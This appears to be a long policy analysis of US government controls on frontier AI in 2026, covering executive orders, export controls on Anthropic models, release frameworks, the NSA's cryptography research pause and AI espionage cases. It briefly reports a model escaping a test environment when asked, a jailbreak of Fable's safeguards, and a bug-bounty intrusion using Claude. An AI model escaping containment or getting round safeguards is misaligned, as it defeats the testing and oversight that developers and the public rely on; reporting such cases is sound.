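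The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require the program to develop options, "including potential nationalization", for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. Congress would have to act again before the government took over anything. The bill itself would control release, allow classified testing, and give the government copies of a company's most valuable files, but it would not forbid the company to publish those files.

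### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic forced Washington to address the issue in April 2026. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (2026), by the New York lawyer Katherine Forrest, describes what followed. On April 7 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, and about a week later it said it would withhold the model from the public. According to Anthropic, Mythos had found security flaws in all operating systems and browsers. When testers asked the model to try to escape from a closed test environment, it succeeded and emailed one of its developers to report the escape. Anthropic gave access to about 20 organizations that ran or supplied much of the country's critical infrastructure, then expanded the group to 150.

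Up to this point, Anthropic had decided on its own that the model was too dangerous to release and had chosen who could be trusted with it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, gave the government a part in both decisions if the developer chose to involve it.

The order published by the White House gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and defense. The NSA director would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Because the test measures only cyber skills, a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at finding software flaws might not be covered.

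The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer could ask officials whether a model it was still building was likely to be covered. If so, it could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days were counted back from this first limited release, which could come well before the public release. An earlier, unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

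The classified material in this arrangement is the standard the government uses to assess models. The order's duty of confidentiality also applies to officials, who must protect a developer's intellectual property and guard against insider threats within the government. Nothing in the order stops the developer from publishing its methods. Its section on frontier models states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models.

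Part of the order would widen access to frontier AI rather than keep it secret. It directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, so that defenders can repair their systems before attackers have equally good models. Such access is hard to reconcile with the isolation Aschenbrenner wanted.

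There are sensible reasons to classify the benchmarks. Developers who knew the test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a published list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA could help other countries' hackers. A secret threshold is harder to defend on those grounds, because a company can't plan a release around a threshold it doesn't know. The order partly addresses this by letting officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the officials decide when to do so.

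The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to other weaknesses. A large developer might refuse to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Companies that do take part may face probing questions about a model's design and training data. Storing the answers in federal systems would make those systems a more attractive target for spies. This risk applies to every proposal in which labs share secrets with the government, and the theft of 22 million clearance files is a reason to take it seriously.

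### Memorandum 11

Three days after the order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about getting AI into the military and intelligence agencies faster. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* confirms that NSPM-11 replaces Biden's October 2024 memorandum, National Security Memorandum-25.

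The memorandum's most important passage for the labs gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. Officials may share intelligence about threats, stage attacks jointly with a company to find its weak points, and help vet its staff and secure its data centers. They may also pay for or take part in security research that companies could not do alone. The memorandum specifically mentions distillation, which secrecy inside a lab does little to prevent.

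This is close to what Anthropic and several think tanks had requested in March 2025, and it goes further than the AI Action Plan of that July. The clearest addition is help with vetting staff, which Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers of Gladstone AI had argued companies couldn't do well enough without the state. But the partnerships are still voluntary, and the memorandum doesn't require labs to reach any level of security. Of the four arrangements described at the start, this is government help with security.

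Under the memorandum, agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off, degrade or secretly change an AI system the military depends on. This would give the Pentagon a good deal of control over the models it buys, but it does not affect what a company may tell the public about them.

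Trump promised a classified annex within 90 days "to address sensitive national security issues". Outsiders can't know what is in it, so they can't rule out that it deals with secrecy at the labs. Still, the memorandum is addressed to officials and says it must operate within existing law. An annex could set what agencies ask of the labs or write into contracts, but it could not classify a model that a company trained with its own money, for the same reasons that the ordinary classification rules can't.

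### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On June 9, Anthropic released two models based on Mythos Preview: Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a restricted group of organizations. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, both ran on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards removed. When Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 normally answered instead.

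Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals. The order relied on export control law, which Washington ordinarily uses to stop goods and technology from reaching particular countries or buyers. Export controls can also apply inside the United States, because letting a foreign national use controlled technology may count as exporting it. The order therefore covered foreigners living in America and Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

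Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and announced that evening that it was shutting off both models for everyone. An AI company generally doesn't know its users' nationalities, and it may know even less about the many who reach its models through other companies' software. Americans lost access to Fable too, although the government had not barred them from using it.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor, previously known flaws, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could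 find them without a jailbreak.

The company also argued more broadly that no developer could make a model that resists every jailbreak, so a standard that forbade narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases. It added that Fable's safeguards had been through thousands of hours of attempted attacks before the launch, with help from the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute. By the company's account, this voluntary testing had not protected it from a compulsory order a few days after the release.

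Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, and it relied on verbal evidence and a report it only believed was the basis of the order. But the government published no evidence of its own. People outside the dispute could not judge whether officials had averted a serious danger or misread a routine demonstration.

The order did not classify anything. Anthropic could still publish anything about how it had built Fable, and its American employees could keep working with the model without clearances. But the treatment of foreign staff resembles what some advocates of secrecy wanted. Because the leading labs rely heavily on researchers from abroad, an order like this one could shut many people out of their own work overnight based on nationality alone, whereas under a clearance process, each person would at least be assessed individually.

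The government lifted the controls in stages. It first authorized a partial return of Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On June 30, 18 days after the order, Anthropic said that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on both models. The company began restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), which called the result "a fragile truce".

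Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent, fair and clear process based on technical facts. It objected that this order had none of those qualities.

### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI did what the government wanted without being ordered to. It had told officials about its plans for GPT-5.6 and shown them what the model could do. On June 26, two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown, it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked it to limit the release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" on X and said the company had planned an open launch and was working to get there as fast as it could. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

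The limit lasted 12 days and, like the order to Anthropic, restricted who could use a model but not who could know how OpenAI had made it. It is unclear how voluntary the limit was. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. A company would be foolish to refuse the government just after seeing a competitor lose its best products without having refused any specific request.

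The timing supports Conner's account, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI gave way out of fear. Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview in April without any order, and OpenAI may have had similar worries about its own model. The June 12 directive did not legally contradict the executive order, though Conner calls it a "stark contradiction." The order disclaims licensing power only for its own section, and the Commerce Department was using a different law. Still, that distinction would have done little to reassure a company deciding whether to take part in a voluntary review.

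Conner's strongest argument is that officials who choose the trusted partners in private could abuse that power. An administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or delay a company it disliked while approving that company's rival. He has no evidence that either happened with GPT-5.6, and he concedes that another administration might have acted much as this one did over Mythos. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model but require disclosure and give companies access to the courts, which would remove most of the secrecy around the restrictions.

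### A framework that officials would not publish

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the deadline in early August. It was not classified, but the White House refused to publish it. An official told reporters that the government would not "broadcast" information "to everyone" just because it was unclassified, according to The Next Web. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and the administration said it was talking to many more companies. Officials described the finished version at a meeting with the industry on August 4.

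Some attendees felt they had learned little about how the reviews would work, sources told Mitchell (2026) for *SCOOP*, an article in the conservative Daily Signal. Others thought the lack of detail was natural because the framework would change with the technology. Supporters of withholding the framework gave the same reason and also cited national security.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the White House had created a framework that "shapes access to the most advanced AI models" and then chosen to block its release. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw none for hiding how the program works. The distinction is useful because publishing the test questions could help someone cheat, while publishing the procedure would mostly help companies prepare and let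 everyone else notice if officials departed from it.

Samuel Hammond requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask federal agencies for their records. In 2023 he had proposed a secret government project for the most dangerous AI research. The request is compatible with that proposal, because he wanted secrecy to contain dangerous models and never suggested hiding the rules for deciding which models are dangerous.

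He argued that the National Cyber Director's office and the agencies involved can't claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some advice confidential. He called final agency decisions like this one "textbook public records". Because the framework is unclassified, the agencies can't use the exemption for classified information. They might still use others, such as those for companies' trade secrets and internal deliberations. The White House weakened any claim that the document was a draft when it announced that the framework was complete.

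The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, when Conner wrote about it for Lawfare. He asked who had access to the document and whether a participating company could still share a model with a foreign government. The second question matters in practice because Anthropic had let Britain's institute test Fable before its release.

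One detail that became public was that the framework exempted open-weight models for the time being, though officials told companies they were considering whether to include them. This is an odd gap in a system for controlling release. Developers cannot recall published weights, whereas Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours, so review before release is most valuable for open-weight models. But the exemption fits the administration's stated wish, in the 2025 Action Plan, for American open models to spread around the world.

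### Government shares and government secrets

While officials argued over releases, politicians debated who should own the AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a half share, and Trump officials had reportedly discussed smaller stakes. In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full nationalization.

These ideas differ from Aschenbrenner's project, though both would make the state a party to the companies' business. The US government could own half of OpenAI while the company went on selling its models to the public, and if the government wanted dividends, it would have good reason to encourage the sales. Secrecy does not require state ownership either. Under Arnold's proposal, models would become state secrets but stay in private hands.

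Government ownership affects secrecy indirectly. Full nationalization would almost certainly bring a lab's methods under the ordinary classification rules. The effect of a half share is less clear. Officials might use their votes to make management tighten security or stop publishing, but that would still be company secrecy, even with the government as the largest shareholder. A minority stake of the kind Trump's officials discussed would give the government less influence.

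The debate about ownership therefore settles very little about secrecy. A public owner could just as well insist on openness, arguing that taxpayers had paid for the research. Anyone proposing nationalization would need to say separately whether the labs should publish, who could access the weights, and whether researchers would need clearances.

### Bills to block models, and a plan to publish the hazard levels

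By the fall of 2026, Congress was mainly debating how to write the power to stop a model's release into law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September senators were negotiating a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

Three stronger bills were under discussion by early December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, a draft SAFE AI Act from House members of both parties, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Schiff's bill goes furthest, requiring companies to get approval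 before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing.

These bills would give release controls the statutory basis that Anthropic said the June order lacked. They are much closer to the licensing system that Mark and Scher described in their 2025 legal study than to classification. They would still let researchers publish training methods, which Mark and Scher saw as the gap in licensing alone. Anyone who thinks training methods pose the greatest danger will find the bills inadequate, however strict their release controls.

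Meanwhile, a body called the White House SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Auditors can sign confidentiality agreements, so a lab's secrets needn't become public, but more people will know them.

A congressional plan from November 2026 combines inspections with public standards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which names no author, proposes that the government treat AI as it treats nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons. Advocates of secrecy had made the same comparisons, but this plan uses them to support safety rules. It is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels that set out how a laboratory should handle a given germ.

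NIST, the national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, a broader range than the hacking test in Executive Order 14409. The agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for putting them into effect. A developer could then see what was expected of its next model, and a court could use the same document to decide whether the developer had been careless.

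Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to facilities and models during development, and would test whether the safeguards matched the risk, including the risk of theft. They would deal only with national security and have no say over content moderation or business decisions. Companies that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would have to tell the government about known dangers and serious incidents, and could face penalties for knowingly concealing serious risks.

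Under the plan, an examiner might order a lab to protect a set of weights more strongly, but the plan would not classify them or stop researchers from publishing a method. It doesn't specify whether the tests would be public. The agencies could reasonably publish the levels and keep the test questions secret, as Chilson's distinction would allow. Similarly, a virus researcher can look up what a high-security laboratory requires without learning how to make the virus more dangerous. Equally specific levels would be harder to write for AI, because biologists, unlike AI developers, usually know beforehand what they are working with.

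## The 2026 request to halt AI research on codebreaking

In the fall of 2026, the NSA reportedly asked three AI companies to stop using their models to look for weaknesses in encryption. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and it protects bank logins, military messages and much else. Much of it depends on math problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Anyone who found a fast way to solve them might be able to read data that others thought was safe.

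The government and two of the companies have confirmed that AI research exposed such weaknesses. The evidence for the pause comes from unnamed sources, and the strictest measures reported in the press were still under consideration in early December.

### From open papers to private reports

In July 2026, Anthropic still published work of this kind. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let people check who sent a message. HAWK is post-quantum, meaning it should withstand quantum computers, which could solve some of the problems behind today's encryption much faster than ordinary computers. The other attack works on simplified versions of AES, a very widely used cipher, that scramble data in fewer rounds than the full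 version. Neither attack affected any system in use.

Other discoveries were more sensitive. According to VandeHei's (2026) Axios article, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in private that summer that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

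These reports alarmed the NSA, and the Trump administration asked the labs to pause. VandeHei writes that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

### When the labs stopped

The New York Times reported the request on December 3. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the newspaper's sources said the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research, except for work by a small team at each company that would coordinate closely with the agency.

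Reuters gave a fuller account on December 6, in a story that also ran as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Its two unnamed sources said Google had paused too, and that Google's research had effectively stopped in November. One of them said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. Reuters did not say when OpenAI stopped, but noted that The Information had reported at the end of November that OpenAI had recently paused.

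Other accounts of the timing are not fully consistent. Wheatley (2026), summarizing the Reuters story for SiliconANGLE in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, dates OpenAI's pause to November and the order to halt to the first week of December. An order that late could not have caused Anthropic to stop in October. According to Faisal, the Times reported that the request came weeks earlier. VandeHei gives no date and says it is unclear whether all the labs complied. The NSA may have approached them at different times, or Anthropic may have slowed down before it received a formal request.

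Anthropic also published new AI-discovered results on November 30, during its reported pause, about lattice-based cryptography, a leading type of post-quantum encryption. The researchers may have finished this work before October, or the pause may have allowed some projects to continue.

### The public warning and the joint statement

On December 2, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency and the National Cyber Director's office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use. The agencies said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat", in a statement quoted in *Feds*, an article for The Record (Matishak and Martin, 2026). In a separate press release, the NSA (2026) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The release did not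 name any company or algorithm, or mention a pause.

Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supported the faster move. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). VandeHei said it came sooner than even the AI companies had expected.

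There were good reasons to warn people while keeping the details secret. Replacing encryption takes time, and some devices have it built into hardware that their owners may never be able to update. The NSA also said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Hiding a weakness does nothing to protect that data if another country finds the same weakness. But other countries also learned from the warning that there was something to find. The warning also immediately drove down the price of Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, by more than 20 percent, according to Wheatley.

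In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the government (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies planned to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

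The companies also said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They were adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

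The statement defends testing encryption as best practice, because a system becomes trusted by surviving repeated attempts to break it. It also cites the argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. It does not mention a pause, and the companies may only have been defending their earlier work, but the passage reads like polite disagreement with a halt.

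### Clearances and a first look at discoveries

Reuters reported that the NSA was considering going further. The measures under consideration would require people in the AI industry to have US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, give the agency a first look at any significant codebreaking discovery made with AI, and limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun to impose such limits on users.

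The NSA had shared these proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether it meant them as formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to questions, and OpenAI referred Reuters to the joint statement. Private employees often need clearances for sensitive government work, but the government has rarely required them for theoretical science. Reuters said a clearance requirement could be the strictest American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and eventually failed to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs.

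It is unclear what legal power the NSA would use. Executive Order 13526 lists cryptology among the subjects that officials may classify, but it would not ordinarily cover a weakness that Anthropic found with its own model and money.

The small teams described by The New York Times could change this if they worked under a government contract, because officials could then classify their results and require their members to hold security clearances. None of the press accounts mentions such a contract, but one of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose access to it.

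VandeHei writes that the NSA scrutinizes the labs' unreleased models more closely than it has disclosed and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models." He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how officials handled the encryption problem. He names neither the models nor his sources, so it is hard to tell how far this oversight extends beyond the known cases.

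### Support, doubts and frustration

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and leader of the president's Super Intelligence Task Force, responded to the joint statement by calling cooperation between the companies and the government "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security", VandeHei reports. In that remark, Clayton supported cooperation in general but did not confirm that the companies had stopped any research.

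Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast broadcast on December 6 that the government had "correctly" claimed for itself the decisions about how this sensitive work proceeds and "who sees what when", according to Reuters. He called encryption a bit of a "special case" because the government has such a strong interest in it. He therefore accepted state control over one kind of research for a reason that would not apply to most of OpenAI's work.

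Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, wanted careful disclosure without a slowdown. She welcomed closer coordination between AI labs, security agencies and cryptographers (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She agreed that researchers should disclose dangerous weaknesses responsibly, especially when others need time to fix them. But she argued that cryptography is strong because people have openly attacked it for decades, and that AI can help design better systems as well as break old ones. She also doubted that a few labs or a single country could contain mathematical discoveries.

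Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest, but her distinction between keeping research secret and stopping it is useful. A lab can keep an attack secret while its researchers study it and look for a defense. If they stop, they may not find out how serious the weakness is or whether the replacement has a similar one.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, thought the NSA's plan would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. This is a strong objection to permanent restrictions but a weaker one to a short delay, since the secret might only have to last until the most important systems had changed their encryption.

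Soghoian also distrusted the NSA because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. He said "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots" (quoted by Wheatley). If the NSA saw every discovery first, it could use a weakness for spying before anyone else could fix it. In this case, the NSA warned the public sooner than the companies expected, which is evidence against the worst suspicions. But outsiders don't know which weaknesses the labs reported, so they can't check whether the warning covered all of them.

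Reuters' sources said that cryptographers and researchers at the labs were frustrated. One complained that leading American AI companies were at a virtual standstill just when everyone was worrying about old encryption. One source said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates are for AI in general, so they don't show how close Chinese researchers are to the same discoveries.

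### How the case compares with the proposals

The answers to the opening section's four questions differ between what the labs confirmed, what they reportedly agreed to, and what the NSA was considering.

| Question | Confirmed by Anthropic and OpenAI | Reported pause | Measures under consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What becomes secret? | The weaknesses, the methods for finding them and exact discovery dates | No existing information; most new research stops | Probably significant discoveries, though the scope is unclear |
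| Who holds it? | The companies, which reported the weaknesses to the government | The companies, with small teams coordinating with the NSA | The companies' cleared staff and the NSA |
| Who decides? | The companies, after consulting the government | The NSA asks and each company agrees | The NSA or another agency |
| What compels obedience? | The companies' own rules | No known legal order | Unknown |

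Under the confirmed measures, companies keep information secret with advice from the government. The clearance proposal is closer to compulsory classification, particularly the system for private research that Mark and Scher described. But it would cover a much smaller field, and no new law has given the NSA that power. Arnold's top tier would also require clearances, but for everyone working on a high-risk model, whatever they were researching.

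Aschenbrenner would probably have supported the clearances but not the pause. He too feared Chinese theft, but he wanted American researchers to keep working under much better security. Stopping the work is closer to MIRI's approach of preventing dangerous discoveries. But MIRI's draft agreement would also bind China, whereas the NSA's request went only to American companies.

The request also differs from the threat Marc Andreessen said he heard from Biden officials in 2024, that they could classify the mathematics behind AI. The NSA was worried instead about mathematics that AI had helped discover. As far as the press accounts show, the labs could keep improving their models and choose whether to publish their training methods.

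### What the pause says about voluntary compliance

If the reports are accurate, three competitors largely stopped a promising line of research without a public order or a new law. This is the best evidence so far that voluntary restrictions can work at the leading labs. The halt is especially striking because Anthropic and OpenAI had reported their discoveries themselves, despite the risk of government interference.

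The companies had unusually good reasons to cooperate. They depend on the same encryption as everyone else, so a leaked attack could expose their own data. They don't sell codebreaking, so a pause would cost them little revenue. The NSA also approached several leading labs, so a company that paused had less reason to fear falling behind its American rivals.

It is also unclear how free the companies felt to refuse, given the government's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June and the NSA director's role under Executive Order 14409. No source reports officials threatening anyone over cryptography, but a company with models awaiting release would have had reason to stay on good terms with the NSA.

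A voluntary pause is also hard to define. The labs found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, which they say they do to learn what a model can do before the public gets it. If the pause covers those tests, a lab might release a model without knowing how good it is at breaking codes, but if it doesn't, researchers may keep making the discoveries that the NSA wanted to prevent. The companies have not said publicly what the pause covers, and outsiders cannot check whether they keep to it.

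### Why codebreaking is a special case

Even if every lab complied, that would be weak evidence of whether labs would accept secrecy for frontier research in general. Codebreaking is a small part of their work, and the NSA has long experience of keeping such research secret. The NSA can also assess a claimed attack and judge which systems are at risk. No agency has comparable experience with the training methods that make a general-purpose model more capable.

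In cryptography, secrecy also has a natural end point. Once organizations have replaced a weak algorithm, an attack on it is much less valuable, although it could still expose data that spies copied earlier. By contrast, an improved AI training method stays valuable until someone finds a better one, so a government that wanted to contain it might need years of restrictions on the researchers who know it.

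A pause in improving models would also harm companies far more. A company can stop looking for weaknesses in encryption and still release a better model next month, but if it stopped improving its models, it could lose customers, investors and staff. The companies' response to a few months without codebreaking research is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a pause in improving models.

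Even this narrow field is difficult to separate from the rest of AI research. Codebreaking draws on general mathematical ability, which the labs are trying to improve for other reasons. A future model might find a serious cryptographic weakness during an ordinary test or while helping a mathematician with a different problem. The NSA could ask to see the result first, but it could not reliably prevent such discoveries without restricting much more than cryptography research.

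## Would state secrecy work, and what would it cost?

Supporters of state secrecy assume that foreign states can take what the labs know, that rivals would stay behind if they couldn't take it, and that the protection would be worth the slower research. Nobody has settled these factual questions, but there is much more evidence on them now than when Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024.

### What thieves are known to have taken

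The best-documented case is Linwei Ding's, the Google engineer whose arrest Aschenbrenner used as an example. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and began founding another. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Ding told investors he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

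The department's list of what Ding took doesn't include model weights. The software might count as an algorithmic secret in RAND's broad sense, since it helps Google train and run models.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had pointed to his application to a government talent program in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. But the judge found no sign that any of his colleagues in China worked for the state, according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google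 engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Ding received a sentence of one day less than a year, Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing. In October the US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company and on the startup investor MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

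Supporters of classification can fairly say that an insider stole some of Google's most valuable engineering and got less than a year in prison. If the law had made the files secret, prosecutors might also not have had to prove whom he meant to help. Opponents can answer that he was convicted under ordinary law, and that the proven theft was for a private business. The trial did not establish that any Chinese lab built a better model because of the theft.

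The other public cases are less serious or less certain. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their latest technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024). The company didn't think the hacker had ties to a foreign government, Fortune (2024) reported, but researchers' conversations are an obvious place to look for algorithmic secrets. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but didn't inform law enforcement, and the public learned of the breach only in July 2024.

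In September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on a charge of trying to intercept conversations, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The complaint doesn't say what he wanted to do with the recordings, and no court has judged the charge. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had taken weights, source code or customer data.

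Secrets also leak from one American company to another. In a 2025 lawsuit, Elon Musk's xAI alleged that a former researcher had admitted in writing to taking secrets about its Grok model, and that he planned to bring them to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Screening for foreign spies would do little to stop such leaks, but a single national project would leave researchers no rival American employer to take secrets to.

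In July 2026 the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and from there reached OpenAI's private code. Hacktron was testing OpenAI's defenses and reported the flaws for a $6,500 reward. OpenAI has since fixed them, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Nobody stole anything, but a hostile intelligence service could have tried the same route.

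None of these cases is a proven theft of a frontier model's weights by a foreign state. The claim that such thefts happen comes from anonymous testimony, mainly from insiders who told Harris and Harris that state hackers were "regularly" stealing leading models' weights. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence against this claim, because companies may not detect a theft and, as the OpenAI breach shows, they have commercial reasons to keep quiet about any they discover.

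The US government could do the most to settle this. If its spies found an American lab's weights or code on a Chinese network, officials could say so without revealing how they knew. Labs could also report every serious breach in confidence to an agency that published only the totals. Developers could check whether the weights of any model that a Chinese company published derived from their own. But this check would miss a stolen model that a state used in private, which is what most worries advocates of secrecy.

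Meanwhile the labs have become harder to spy on. Drawing on Financial Times reporting, Constantin (2026) writes in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put parts of its offices behind turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees, and even senior vice-presidents at Meta need prior approval to enter its Superintelligence Lab. In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and would continue to do so.

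Any estimate of how much security state secrecy would add should start from the labs of 2026, which are better protected than those Aschenbrenner described but may still be far from stopping a determined state. One former OpenAI researcher told the Harris brothers his or her guess was that the company's leaders knew about the danger and had decided that losing the race would hurt them more than a mild reprimand for bad security. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*, reports that after the allegations, military investigators said they were helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives found the government's help one-sided.

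### How far behind Chinese models are

Secrecy can preserve a lead only if there is one. In late 2026, Chinese open-weight models trailed the best American ones by some months, and the best of them was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The model still scored 81 percent on a hacking test, up from its predecessor's 33 percent, The Next Web reported in October. Anyone can now download the model, so keeping American weights secret would not keep that level of hacking skill from the public.

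The gap between open and closed models is only a rough guide to the gap between the countries. Some Chinese models are closed too, including Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which the company says rivals the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. The leading American labs also have stronger models that they haven't released. The real American lead could be longer or shorter than it appears in public tests. The US government sees some unreleased models, so it can judge the lead better than outsiders.

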